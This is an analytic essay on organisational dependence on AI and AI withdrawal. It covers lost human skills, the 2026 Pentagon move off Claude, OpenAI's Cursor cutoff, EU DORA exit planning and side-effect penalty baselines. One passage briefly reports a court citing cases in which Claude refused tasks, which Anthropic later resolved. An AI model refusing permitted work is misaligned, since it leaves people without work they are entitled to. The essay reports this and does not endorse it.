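Removing an AI system doesn't return an organisation to its earlier state. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title phrase for anything an AI system leaves behind that continues to influence decisions. Frimpong distinguishes six kinds: damaged trust, unresolved responsibility, lost human capability, distorted data, leftover procedures and continuing disadvantage for people the system treated unfairly.

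The accounting firm that Frimpong cites lost a capability. Leftover procedures are a separate problem. For example, a hospital that removed its AI scan reader might still book as many patients as the system could handle, with too few doctors on the night shift to read their scans.

Distorted data could make recovery harder. For four years the hospital's archive has recorded the system's readings, including its mistakes. Doctors who retrained on those scans could learn the mistakes too, unless someone had confirmed the diagnoses independently. A world model would need to track how much of the archive came from the system.

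These categories are helpful, but the paper's two main examples provide little evidence about lost capability. One is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect on Amazon's recruiters is an inference, since nobody has published an account of what happened afterwards. The other is an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and in 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. That harm outlasted the algorithm but began while it was in use, so it isn't an example of harm that appears only on withdrawal.

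Frimpong proposes a protocol for decommissioning AI systems, in which organisations would preserve a record of the system's decisions, review what went wrong and decide who is responsible for what remains. Organisations would probably need pressure from regulators or customers to adopt it. The accounting firm would have needed to start this work before it removed the software, because by then its staff could no longer list what the software did.

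### What a world model could include

A world model could represent an organisation's knowledge of a task with four variables:

| Variable | Accounting firm, 2015 | Fogbank, 2000 | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do the task unaided | Few, and the key user soon left | Almost none | Yes, but only by testing them |
| Time since anyone last did it unaided | About seven years | About a decade | Yes, from work records |
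| State of the records | Tax law, a software manual and old client files | Few | Their extent, but not whether they are complete |
| Time to train a replacement | Unknown | Two years, by the NNSA's estimate | Only by training someone |

Checking job titles is a poor substitute for testing what people can do. The firm employed several accountants who were responsible for depreciation, so a verifier that counted them would have found nothing wrong.

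The time since anyone last did the task unaided is the easiest of the four to collect. If it rises every month, that is a good reason to test people's skills, though it doesn't measure skill, since people retain some skills for years. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues similarly suggest watching whether staff understand the steps, keep their knowledge up to date and check the results, because these habits are easier to observe than skill.

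The hardest thing to measure is whether the records are complete. An auditor can count manuals and check their dates, but won't notice a missing step that nobody knows about. The most direct way to find one is to have someone do the whole job using only the records, then compare the result with one known to be right. The accounting firm could have done this at little expense by asking an accountant to prepare one client's report by hand each year. Comparing it with the software's version would have shown what the records lacked while the software was still running.

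A trial of this kind is less reliable when the real task is much larger. The NNSA learned from its pilot plant which techniques affected the quality of Fogbank, but the new facility still produced unusable batches. It had done less work at the pilot plant than it had planned, so a fuller trial might have found the problem.

A cautious verifier could count only people who had recently completed such a trial. At the accounting firm the count would have been zero, and managers would have had to decide whether that was acceptable before they removed the software.

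## Forced changes of AI supplier in 2026

Unlike the Finnish accounting firm, which chose when to give up its software, two large groups of AI users had to prepare in 2026 for changes they hadn't chosen. In February, President Trump ordered US government agencies to stop using the models of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. In August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. Both decisions followed disputes about how customers might use the models, rather than breakdowns.

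### Why customers stay with a supplier

Economists call the cost of changing supplier a switching cost. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) reviews the research on it. A customer stays with its supplier when the switching cost exceeds the gain from leaving, even if a rival is now cheaper or better. This lock-in allows the supplier to raise its prices later, so suppliers compete hard for new customers, often with low introductory prices.

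Suppose a rival's scan reader would save the hospital €10,000 a month, or €360,000 over a three-year contract. Switching would cost €120,000 now and €10,000 more for each month the hospital waits, because it keeps connecting equipment to its present system. The hospital would gain by switching in the first two years. After that, switching would cost more than it saves, so the hospital stays, although the rival is still cheaper every month.

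For an AI system, the switching cost has several parts:

- Engineers have to connect the new model to the customer's other software.
- Some of the customer's data may be in the old supplier's system, in a format that the new one can't read.
- Prompts that suit one model may not suit another. According to Plushcap's *Improving Cursor's agent for OpenAI Codex models*, a summary of a post by Cursor, the company adapted its tools and prompts to a single OpenAI model. The customer also has to repeat its tests.
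- Hospitals and armies need safety or security approval before they can use a new model.
- Staff have to learn what the new model does well and where it makes mistakes.

Most of these costs grow with use, because each new task needs its own connections, prompts and tests.

Lock-in explains why customers stay with a supplier they could leave. If the supplier withdraws, the hospital must pay the switching cost whether or not it gains anything, and time may matter more than money. If the hospital needs five months to install a replacement and has two and a half months' notice, it will have no scan reader for two and a half months.

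### The order to stop using Claude

The US government had used Anthropic's models since 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI company to have its tools in agencies doing classified work, according to an October 2026 BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

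The Pentagon argued that both terms have many grey areas, and that it couldn't negotiate individual cases with a private company. It held that military rules should govern the use of any tool the military buys. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the Pentagon's final offer, saying the company could not "in good conscience" accept it, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

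Trump issued his order the next day. Most agencies had to stop using Anthropic's systems immediately (Werner, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Anthropic Ties Over Dispute on Military Use of AI*), but the Pentagon had six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do business with it. According to his statement, quoted in WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon in the meantime.

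Anthropic called the designation "legally unsound" and said the government had never before publicly applied it to an American company (The Nightly, *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security*). The Pentagon confirmed the designation on 5 March, "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026).

### What proved hard to replace

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, and the US military was using Claude in the campaign. Much of this use was through Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir that organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Claude and other language models then analysed the data, for example to identify possible targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

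In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month to start moving these operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If Anthropic had stopped serving the military on the day of the order, the Pentagon would have had no replacement ready at the start of a war.

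The six months ended in late August with the move unfinished. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. On 5 October, 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

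Accounts conflict on when Maven's work moved off Claude. Michael said in September that all of it had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude in the last week of September, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the change as easy. Many of the BBC's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how much they knew. Both accounts may be partly right if Palantir moved the main functions early and some users kept Claude for other work.

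Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play". The evidence supports her on Maven, but the Pentagon has not said why it missed its deadline. It may also have been reluctant to change software during a war.

Anthropic's Mythos models may have been harder to replace than its others. Pentagon staff kept using them throughout the dispute, according to one of the BBC's sources. In an October court filing supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, which has advanced cybersecurity skills, as an example of what could be lost by excluding the company. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes the filing.

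### How the courts have ruled

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains the rulings. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was invalid and that it unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

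The appeals court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory change it through updates. It also cited cases in which Claude had refused tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them. The concern about updates would apply to almost any company that trains and maintains its own model, including the Pentagon's new suppliers, even though the Pentagon prefers their terms.

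Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic wins, contractors that have just removed Claude may be free to bring it back, so they face legal uncertainty as well as the cost of switching.

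### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor lets programmers choose between models from several companies. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models.

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI's reasons may not have been purely contractual, because it competes with xAI's Grok models and Musk had lost a lawsuit against it in May.

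The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed to end the service on 12 November, 76 days after its announcement, and said this was the longest notice the contract allowed. It also said it would give Cursor no new models in the meantime, which was already a partial withdrawal because models improve every few months.

Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's model traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. He had reason to play down the loss, but Cursor did offer other models, including its own. Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, built with its new owner's AI unit. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*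 reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

Programmers who preferred OpenAI's models could also buy access directly from OpenAI and connect it to Cursor. According to an OpenAI help page, this would not work for autocomplete, automatic model selection, agents running in the cloud, scheduled automations, or Cursor's tools for other programs. A person typing questions could therefore keep the same model, but a company that had built an automated process on Cursor might have had to adapt it to a different model.

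The cut-off never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the product now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, the most advanced. The agreement also includes stronger protections on how customers use the models and their outputs, but neither company has published the details.

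OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats some guesses from TechCrunch, such as that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public. Customers can't plan around motives like these. Cursor's users had to prepare for a withdrawal in August, then turned out not to need those preparations in December.

### Comparing the two cases

| | The Pentagon and Claude | Cursor and OpenAI's models |
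|---|---|---|
| Who decided to end the service | The customer | The supplier |
| Notice | Six months | 76 days |
| Substitutes | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, but not ready for all classified work | Claude, Grok and others, already in the product |
| Time to switch | About seven months | Moments for a user choosing another model, unknown for automated processes |
| Cost of switching | Unknown | Unknown |
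| Outcome | The Pentagon reported on 5 October that it had stopped | New agreement on 2 December |

The Pentagon had more than twice as much notice as Cursor and still missed its deadline. This did little visible harm, because the Pentagon had set the deadline itself and Anthropic's models kept working. Cursor's deadline was set by OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept to it, any customer who needed seven months to switch would have spent more than four months without a replacement.

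Notice therefore protects a customer only if it lasts longer than switching takes, because the customer can't rely on an extension. The hospital should compare the notice period in its contract with a realistic estimate of its own switching time. EU law already requires banks to plan how they would leave important IT suppliers. An estimate based on the Cursor case would be unreliable, since nobody had to complete the switch.

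### Where lock-in was weaker than feared

Many users changed models quickly. Within about a week of Trump's order, an investor in defence start-ups told Capital Brief that companies were already replacing Claude. These companies may have had much less to move than the Pentagon, and they also risked losing contracts if they delayed.

Language models are easier to replace than most business software because they all accept instructions in ordinary language. The accounting firm's new system lacked a function the old one had, and nobody could add it by rewording a request. A programmer whose preferred model disappears from Cursor can send the same request to another model and may get an equally good answer.

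Michael claimed that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but he offered no data. A defence official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official blamed restrictions on the government systems, which didn't allow users to build agents or connect AI to their email, so the comparison shows little about which model is better.

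The most difficult move was in Maven, where the model was part of a larger system on classified networks. The ease of switching therefore depends less on the model than on what the customer has built around it. It also depends on rival models being about equally good. If only one company's model could do a particular job, the customer couldn't switch, even with a simple connection and perfect prompts.

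Rival suppliers may also depend on one another. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. SpaceX, Cursor's owner, was therefore providing computing power to Anthropic, which had offered to fill the gap left by OpenAI. A failure at those data centres could affect both Claude and Grok, just as one faulty file disabled both main and backup systems in the CrowdStrike outage.

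### Depending on a supplier and depending on AI

Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, and the Pentagon now uses several. This reduces its dependency on any one supplier but not on AI, because its analysts moved from one model to another and never had to work without one.

Suppose each supplier of AI scan readers has a 2% chance per year of ending its service, and there is a 1% chance per year that regulators suspend all AI scan readers because of a shared flaw. A hospital with one supplier then has about a 3% chance per year of losing its AI. A second supplier ready to take over would reduce this to just over 1%, if the two suppliers' exits were independent. More suppliers would hardly reduce it further, and the doctors would be no better at reading scans themselves if a suspension came.

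A second supplier could even make that suspension more harmful. If a hospital always has another model ready, its doctors no longer get practice working without AI during outages, so the hospital has more need to schedule that practice.

Some Pentagon staff may be becoming more dependent on AI while the Pentagon reduces its dependence on individual suppliers. One official told Vincent that the official's team must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable. But if nobody ever does the work without AI, the organisation won't know whether they still can.

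Neither case shows that a dependency on AI had already formed, because the reports don't compare the users' unaided work before and after they had the models. The Pentagon's slow move from Claude is evidence that changing suppliers was hard, but a customer in that position can still have staff who could do the work by hand, as the hospital's doctors could in their first month with the scan reader.

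A verifier would need separate measurements for the two kinds of dependency. For dependence on a supplier, it could check how many other models are approved for the same work, when staff last ran that work on one of them, and how long the change took. The Pentagon already relied on one model before the dispute, and anyone with access could have found this out. A verifier that tried to forecast the withdrawal from past cases would have rated it very unlikely, since the government had never publicly designated an American company in this way.

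A verifier cannot use the number of suppliers to judge how much the Pentagon depends on AI itself. To measure that, the Pentagon would have to give some analysts the raw intelligence, ask them to write a brief without any model, and record how long they took and what they missed.

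## The EU's financial resilience law: planning the exit before signing

Before a bank in the EU signs a contract with an important IT supplier, it has to plan how it would leave that supplier and estimate how long the move would take, while it can still choose another. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, imposes this duty and has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. Replacing a supplier can take longer than planned, as when the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude and missed the deadline.

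Banks increasingly rely on outside suppliers. Cloud services took 4% of their IT budgets in 2021 and 17% in 2025, according to Debrecen Sun's *Upgrading Banks’ Capacity to Manage Digital Risks* (2026), which summarises an article by Anneli Tuominen of the European Central Bank (ECB), the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* says that EU financial companies reported 3,383 major IT incidents in 2025 and that failures at suppliers caused about 29% of them. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. DORA also covers the rarer case in which a supplier never resumes service.

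### A duty to be able to leave

The strictest duties apply to services that support a "critical or important function", which roughly means one whose failure would seriously damage the company's finances, services or compliance with the law. For each such service, Article 28 of the official text on EUR-Lex requires an exit strategy. The company must be able to end the contract without disrupting its business, falling short of regulatory requirements or harming its service to clients. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house.

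A bank that couldn't leave its cloud provider would be breaking the law today, even if the provider had worked perfectly for ten years. Like the N-1 rule for power grids, the duty to plan an exit applies however unlikely a failure is, although companies that are small or use simple services can make simpler plans.

The law is stricter in one respect than a rule against dependency would be, because it compares the service clients get after the exit with the service they got before it. If a bank lost its supplier and went back to its old, slower process, it would have lost only a benefit, but the exit would still fail the test because its clients would be getting a worse service.

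### One bank and an AI service

Suppose a bank's software flags 4,000 payments a day as possible fraud, and 80 analysts check 50 each. An AI company offers a service that would check all but the 1,000 hardest cases, so the bank would need only 20 analysts.

DORA would cover this service because the law defines IT services broadly. According to its preamble, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), the definition is deliberately broad and includes digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. Checking payments for fraud is very likely an important function, so the strictest duties apply.

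Before signing, the bank must assess whether the AI company would be hard to replace, and whether the contract would add to its reliance on one supplier or on several closely connected ones. It must also look at subcontractors, because if the AI company runs its models on the cloud service that already hosts the bank's payment system, one failure could stop both. It has to consider what would happen to its data if the supplier went bankrupt and, if the supplier is outside the EU, whether the bank could enforce its rights there. It must also weigh the alternatives and tell its supervisor about the planned contract. Article 28 doesn't require the bank to wait for permission, though other rules may.

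The contract must state notice periods, guarantee the return of the bank's data in an accessible format, and give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier. It must also include an "adequate transition period" in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves to a replacement. The law sets no minimum length for this period, but one month is inadequate if moving to another AI service takes four. A bank that needs longer than the 76 days OpenAI gave Cursor has to ask for more time before it signs, while the supplier still wants its business.

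A transition period doesn't help if the supplier goes bankrupt or its service suddenly crashes, so the bank also needs a fallback. PayTechLaw's *ECB Guide on Cloud Outsourcing* explains that, under the ECB's cloud guidance, a sudden failure must not cause more downtime than the bank's own continuity plan allows.

Suppose the bank can tolerate a delay of one day. If the AI stops, 20 analysts can check 1,000 payments a day, leaving 3,000 unchecked at the end of the first day. Clearing those would take another three days even if no new ones arrived, so a plan that relied only on the analysts would fail.

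A better plan might keep the bank's old rule-based software, which can safely clear the 2,400 simplest cases each day. The remaining 1,600 would need 32 analysts, so the bank would have to train 12 people from other departments to fill in. They may have to do so for the whole four months if the supplier has disappeared. An adequate plan would list these people and who would cover their usual jobs, and include evidence that the old software still runs.

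This plan works when the contract is signed. After four years, the analysts have seen only the hardest cases and the 12 others have seen none. Suppose they now average 30 checks a day each instead of 50. They then check 960 of the 1,600 daily payments, and the backlog grows by 640 a day. The list of people still has the right number of names, and the bank would find the problem only by rehearsing the plan.

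The law requires companies' exit plans to be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically". It doesn't specify how often, or whether the tests must include doing the work with the service switched off. Articles 28 to 30 don't mention whether staff can still do a task they have handed over. A bank could test the transfer of its data successfully and not notice that its staff had lost the skill to do the task. The most demanding rehearsals under DORA simulate cyberattacks, and Debrecen Sun reports that systemically important banks must hold those every three years.

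A supervisor that doubts the bank's exit plan can demand any relevant document, inspect the bank's offices, question its staff, and order the bank to correct a breach or stop a practice. It could therefore ask for the results of the last rehearsal and, if there had been none, require one.

### The register and the nineteen critical providers

Each company must keep a register of all its contracts for outside IT services, marking those that support important functions. As in the CrowdStrike outage, no single customer can see how many others rely on the same supplier, so supervisors combine the registers. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets used this data to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole financial sector (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

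The law's criteria include how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are and how hard it would be to replace. Indirect reliance through subcontractors counts too. In November 2025, the authorities named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the list also covers data centres, networks and specialised financial technology.

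This is close to the running record of shared dependencies that a verifier would need, but it is slow to update. Companies have to report new contracts only once a year, and the authorities update the list yearly. Companies must also tell supervisors about planned contracts for important functions, which partly makes up for the delay.

Each critical provider has a lead overseer, one of the three authorities, which can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. The provider doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but it must agree to them or explain why not within 60 days, and the overseer can publish a refusal. Fines apply only if the provider withholds information, obstructs an investigation or fails to report on what it has done. They can reach 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months, a total of less than two days' turnover.

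Many of the largest providers are American, which further limits the overseers. Financial companies can keep using a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within a year. But overseers can inspect its premises abroad only if the provider consents and the country's authorities don't object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control regulators will have over cloud providers.

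As a last resort, supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of a critical provider that leaves serious risks unaddressed. They must first consider whether this would endanger the banks' own services, and they must give the banks time to carry out their exit plans. If no bank could manage without the provider, supervisors would have a strong reason never to use this power, just as the hospital's operator had a reason to keep renewing its guarantee. Working exit plans therefore protect the banks' clients and help keep supervisors free to act.

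Oversight has started slowly. Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA* reports that the audit of Orange, a French telecoms company on the list, has taken a year, and that Orange doesn't expect the result before February 2027. Orange says the auditors needed time to understand its business. The number of points of concern has fallen from about thirty to nine.

### No AI company on the list yet

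As of 2 December 2026, the list contained no company that mainly sells AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that supervisors expect this to change. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, but gave no date.

The duties on banks apply whether or not a supplier is on this list, so the bank with the fraud service needs an exit plan either way. If its AI supplier isn't listed, though, no authority examines that supplier on behalf of all its customers.

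In July 2026, the three authorities issued a statement on the most advanced AI models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement creates no new legal duties for AI suppliers but indicates how supervisors expect banks to assess them. The statement deals mainly with cyber risk and calls on banks to get better at preventing and detecting attacks. That is a reasonable priority given what recent models can do, but a bank could follow this advice and still have analysts who can no longer check a payment without AI.

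### What supervisors have found so far

The registers seem to have been useful even before supervisors analysed them. According to Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, having to submit one made companies map their dependencies and renegotiate contracts that lacked the required terms.

Other companies still have basic gaps. Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026) summarises findings from 2025 that Malta's financial supervisor published in October 2026. Companies had become better at assessing their reliance on single suppliers, but some contracts lacked terms that DORA requires, and some arrangements had no formal contract. Some companies also weren't testing all the systems behind their important functions every year. Malta is a small market, so these findings may not be typical of the EU.

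Whether exit plans would work is largely unknown. Libnanews' *Banks* reports that the ECB's priorities for 2027–29 include a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud providers. The review will look beyond contracts and examine whether banks could maintain or restore critical functions if a provider could no longer supply its services.

### Plans that nobody rehearses

Critics say many exit plans exist only on paper. Copla, a company that works on DORA compliance, argues in RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* that most institutions think a right to terminate and a notice period are enough. It says a service can be easy to terminate under the contract and still leave the customer stuck. Copla has an interest in making compliance sound hard, but the fraud example suggests it is right on this point.

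The ECB's guide partly answers this. It advises banks to test recovery themselves, using trained staff, and not to rely only on a provider's certificates. CMS's *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services* points out that this goes beyond DORA, which requires banks to test only their own recovery plans. But a recovery test mostly shows that a bank can restore a service after a breakdown, not necessarily that it could manage without the supplier permanently.

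Banks also have a good reason to avoid full rehearsals. IT changes caused 38% of major incidents in 2025, according to Tuominen, and moving a payment system to another supplier is a very large IT change. A bank could rehearse more safely with a small share of the work, for example by sending 5% of flagged payments to the fallback team for a week. That would be enough to show that the analysts had slowed down, but not enough to create a backlog.

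### When every bank has the same exit

A second objection is that the largest providers have no real substitute. Few companies could take over a big bank's cloud services, and those few are probably on the critical list themselves. An outage at Google Cloud in October 2026 and a 24-hour outage at Microsoft that November renewed concern about how few providers the sector relies on.

Lawmakers considered capping this reliance but decided against it. According to the preamble, in Springlex's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (2022), rigid caps might hinder business and restrict the freedom to choose contracts. The law instead relies on each company's own assessment and on the overseers. The preamble describes caps as inappropriate "at this stage", so lawmakers could still introduce them later.

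Exit plans can fail together in the same way as the ten hospitals' purchases. Suppose ten banks use one provider and each plans to move to a second, which has room for only three of them. Each plan is adequate if only that bank has to leave, but if the first provider fails, seven banks will be unable to move to the second. The registers show which provider each bank uses now, but supervisors would also have to compare the exit plans to find this problem. Some supervisors could do this in a joint exercise, which the law allows but doesn't require.

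### The cost to smaller companies

A large bank can employ a team to negotiate contracts and run rehearsals, but a small payment company may have to accept a cloud provider's standard terms. The preamble acknowledges that financial companies often struggle to enforce audit rights even when their contracts include them.

The law makes some allowance for size. The smallest companies don't need a formal strategy for supplier risk and can let an independent third party inspect the supplier for them. Authorities can also publish standard contract clauses, which would spare small companies some negotiation. But even the smallest companies need an exit strategy for each important function. That seems right, since a small company's clients also lose their service if it can't cope with losing a supplier, though its plan may only need to be a few pages long.

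Larger companies also complain about the burden of compliance. The French Banking Federation, which represents the reporting banks, told Alliancy that 30% to 40% of the incidents they reported shouldn't have required a report. Its complaint about incident reporting doesn't cover exit plans.

### Making it cheaper to leave

The EU's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, reduces the cost of leaving a provider, whereas DORA requires a bank to show that it could leave. The Data Act has applied since September 2025 to customers of cloud services in every sector, and probably covers many AI models that customers use over the internet.

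Under the Act as adopted in 2023, a cloud provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days. If that isn't technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months but must explain why. The customer can extend the period once, which would suit the bank that needs four months. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including for transferring data out. Providers of basic computing infrastructure must help customers reach comparable results on the new service. Other providers must offer open interfaces and export data in a usable format.

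These rules reduce only some switching costs. The fraud bank would get its data back without a fee, but it would still have to pay to adapt to the new model. The Act also covers only customers who choose to leave, so the bank needs the transition period in its DORA contract to protect it if the supplier withdraws the service.

### From "adequate" to a number

A verifier could use DORA's approach on the day a bank signs a contract, because most of the law's requirements concern present facts. But it couldn't calculate with words such as "adequate" and "sufficiently", so someone would have to replace them with limits. Two fairly simple limits are that the transition period must be longer than the time the bank needs to switch, and that the fallback must be running before the tolerated delay ends.

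The third limit is how old a rehearsal can be before its result no longer counts. The fraud bank's plan was sound at signing but fell short by 640 payments a day four years later, so a single successful test isn't enough. How often the bank should rehearse depends on how fast analysts lose their skill. Since that rate is uncertain, the bank would have to rehearse often at first, and less often only if the results held steady.

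## Impact penalties: what a dependency should be compared with

Over four years, the bank's fraud analysts went from 50 checks a day each to 30. A verifier meant to limit this loss would need a baseline to compare the 30 with. The baseline could be the original 50, last month's figure, or the figure the analysts would have reached by now without the AI service. The loss would always look tiny if it were measured against last month's figure.

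AI researchers have met the same problem in their work on side effects, the incidental damage that an AI system does while pursuing its task. A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase because nobody told it not to. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on changing the world. They call the state or course of events with which they compare an action's effects the "baseline".

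### A reward minus a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built such a penalty from two separate choices: a baseline, and a measure of how far the world has departed from it. Their agent (the AI system) learns by collecting rewards for its task. At each step it receives

*r* − β*d*(*s*; *s′*),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action, *s′* is the baseline state, *d* measures the difference between the two states, and β is the weight of the penalty.

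A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot banned from irreversible actions can't make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. Under a penalty with a suitable β, the robot breaks the eggs because the omelette earns a large reward, but it walks around the vase because the detour takes little time. A verifier doesn't assign rewards, but its specification could set a maximum for *d*.

The paper compares three baselines:

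- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The initial-inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise-inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, but had acted as it did before that.

Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent can do nothing by taking a special action, which has the same effect as turning it off for one step. A simulation in which the agent does nothing therefore also simulates its withdrawal, although the researchers had a different purpose.

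### Twelve months in a call centre

Suppose the staff of a call centre can handle 100 calls an hour unaided and 120 with an AI system. Retirements reduce their unaided capacity by 1 call an hour each month, whether or not they have the system. Using the system reduces it by another 4 each month, because the staff get less practice. Callers notice nothing, since the system makes up for the lost capacity and the centre still handles 120 calls an hour. After 12 months, the staff can handle only 40 calls an hour unaided.

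If *d* is the drop in unaided capacity, the three baselines give very different penalties in month 12:

| Baseline | What the verifier compares with | Unaided capacity there | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The day the system arrived | 100 | 60 |
| Initial inaction | Twelve months without the system | 88 | 48 |
| Stepwise inaction | Eleven months with the system and one without | 44 | 4 |

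(The last row assumes that a month without the system stops the loss of skill but doesn't reverse it.)

The starting-state penalty includes 12 calls that retirements would have removed anyway. The initial-inaction penalty counts only the 48 that the staff lost because of the system. The stepwise penalty is 4 in every month, so a verifier with a limit of 5 a month would approve all twelve months while the losses added up to 48. The hospital's thirty-day guarantees failed in the same way.

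A verifier could keep a running total of the stepwise penalties. Here the total is 48, the same as the initial-inaction penalty, but only because each month's loss adds to the last. If lost skill partly regrew whenever the system was off, the two would differ.

The stepwise penalty also influences the agent less as the dependency grows. In month 1, the centre handles 120 calls an hour with the system on and 99 with it off, a difference of 21. In month 12, it handles 120 with the system on and only 44 with it off, a difference of 76, but the penalty is still 4β. If only the current month counts and each call earns one unit of reward, a β of 10 gives a penalty of 40, which is enough to keep the system off in month 1 but not to make the agent switch it off in month 12.

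If the system stops after month 12, the centre falls from 120 calls an hour to 40, a loss of 80. Of these, 20 are the gain the system brought on its first day, 48 are skill the staff lost by using it, and 12 would have been lost to retirements anyway. Only the 48 leave the centre worse off than if it had never used the system, so the size of the dependency is 48 calls an hour. Of the three baselines, only initial inaction gives this number directly.

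### Two simulated withdrawals

Comparing the present state with the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it reaches the ground, it would break no matter what the agent did next, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, simulations of what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on. They run one rollout from the current state, where the vase is falling, and one from the baseline state, where the agent never dropped it. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized when it lets go. Some versions compare the rollouts at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give distant steps less weight.

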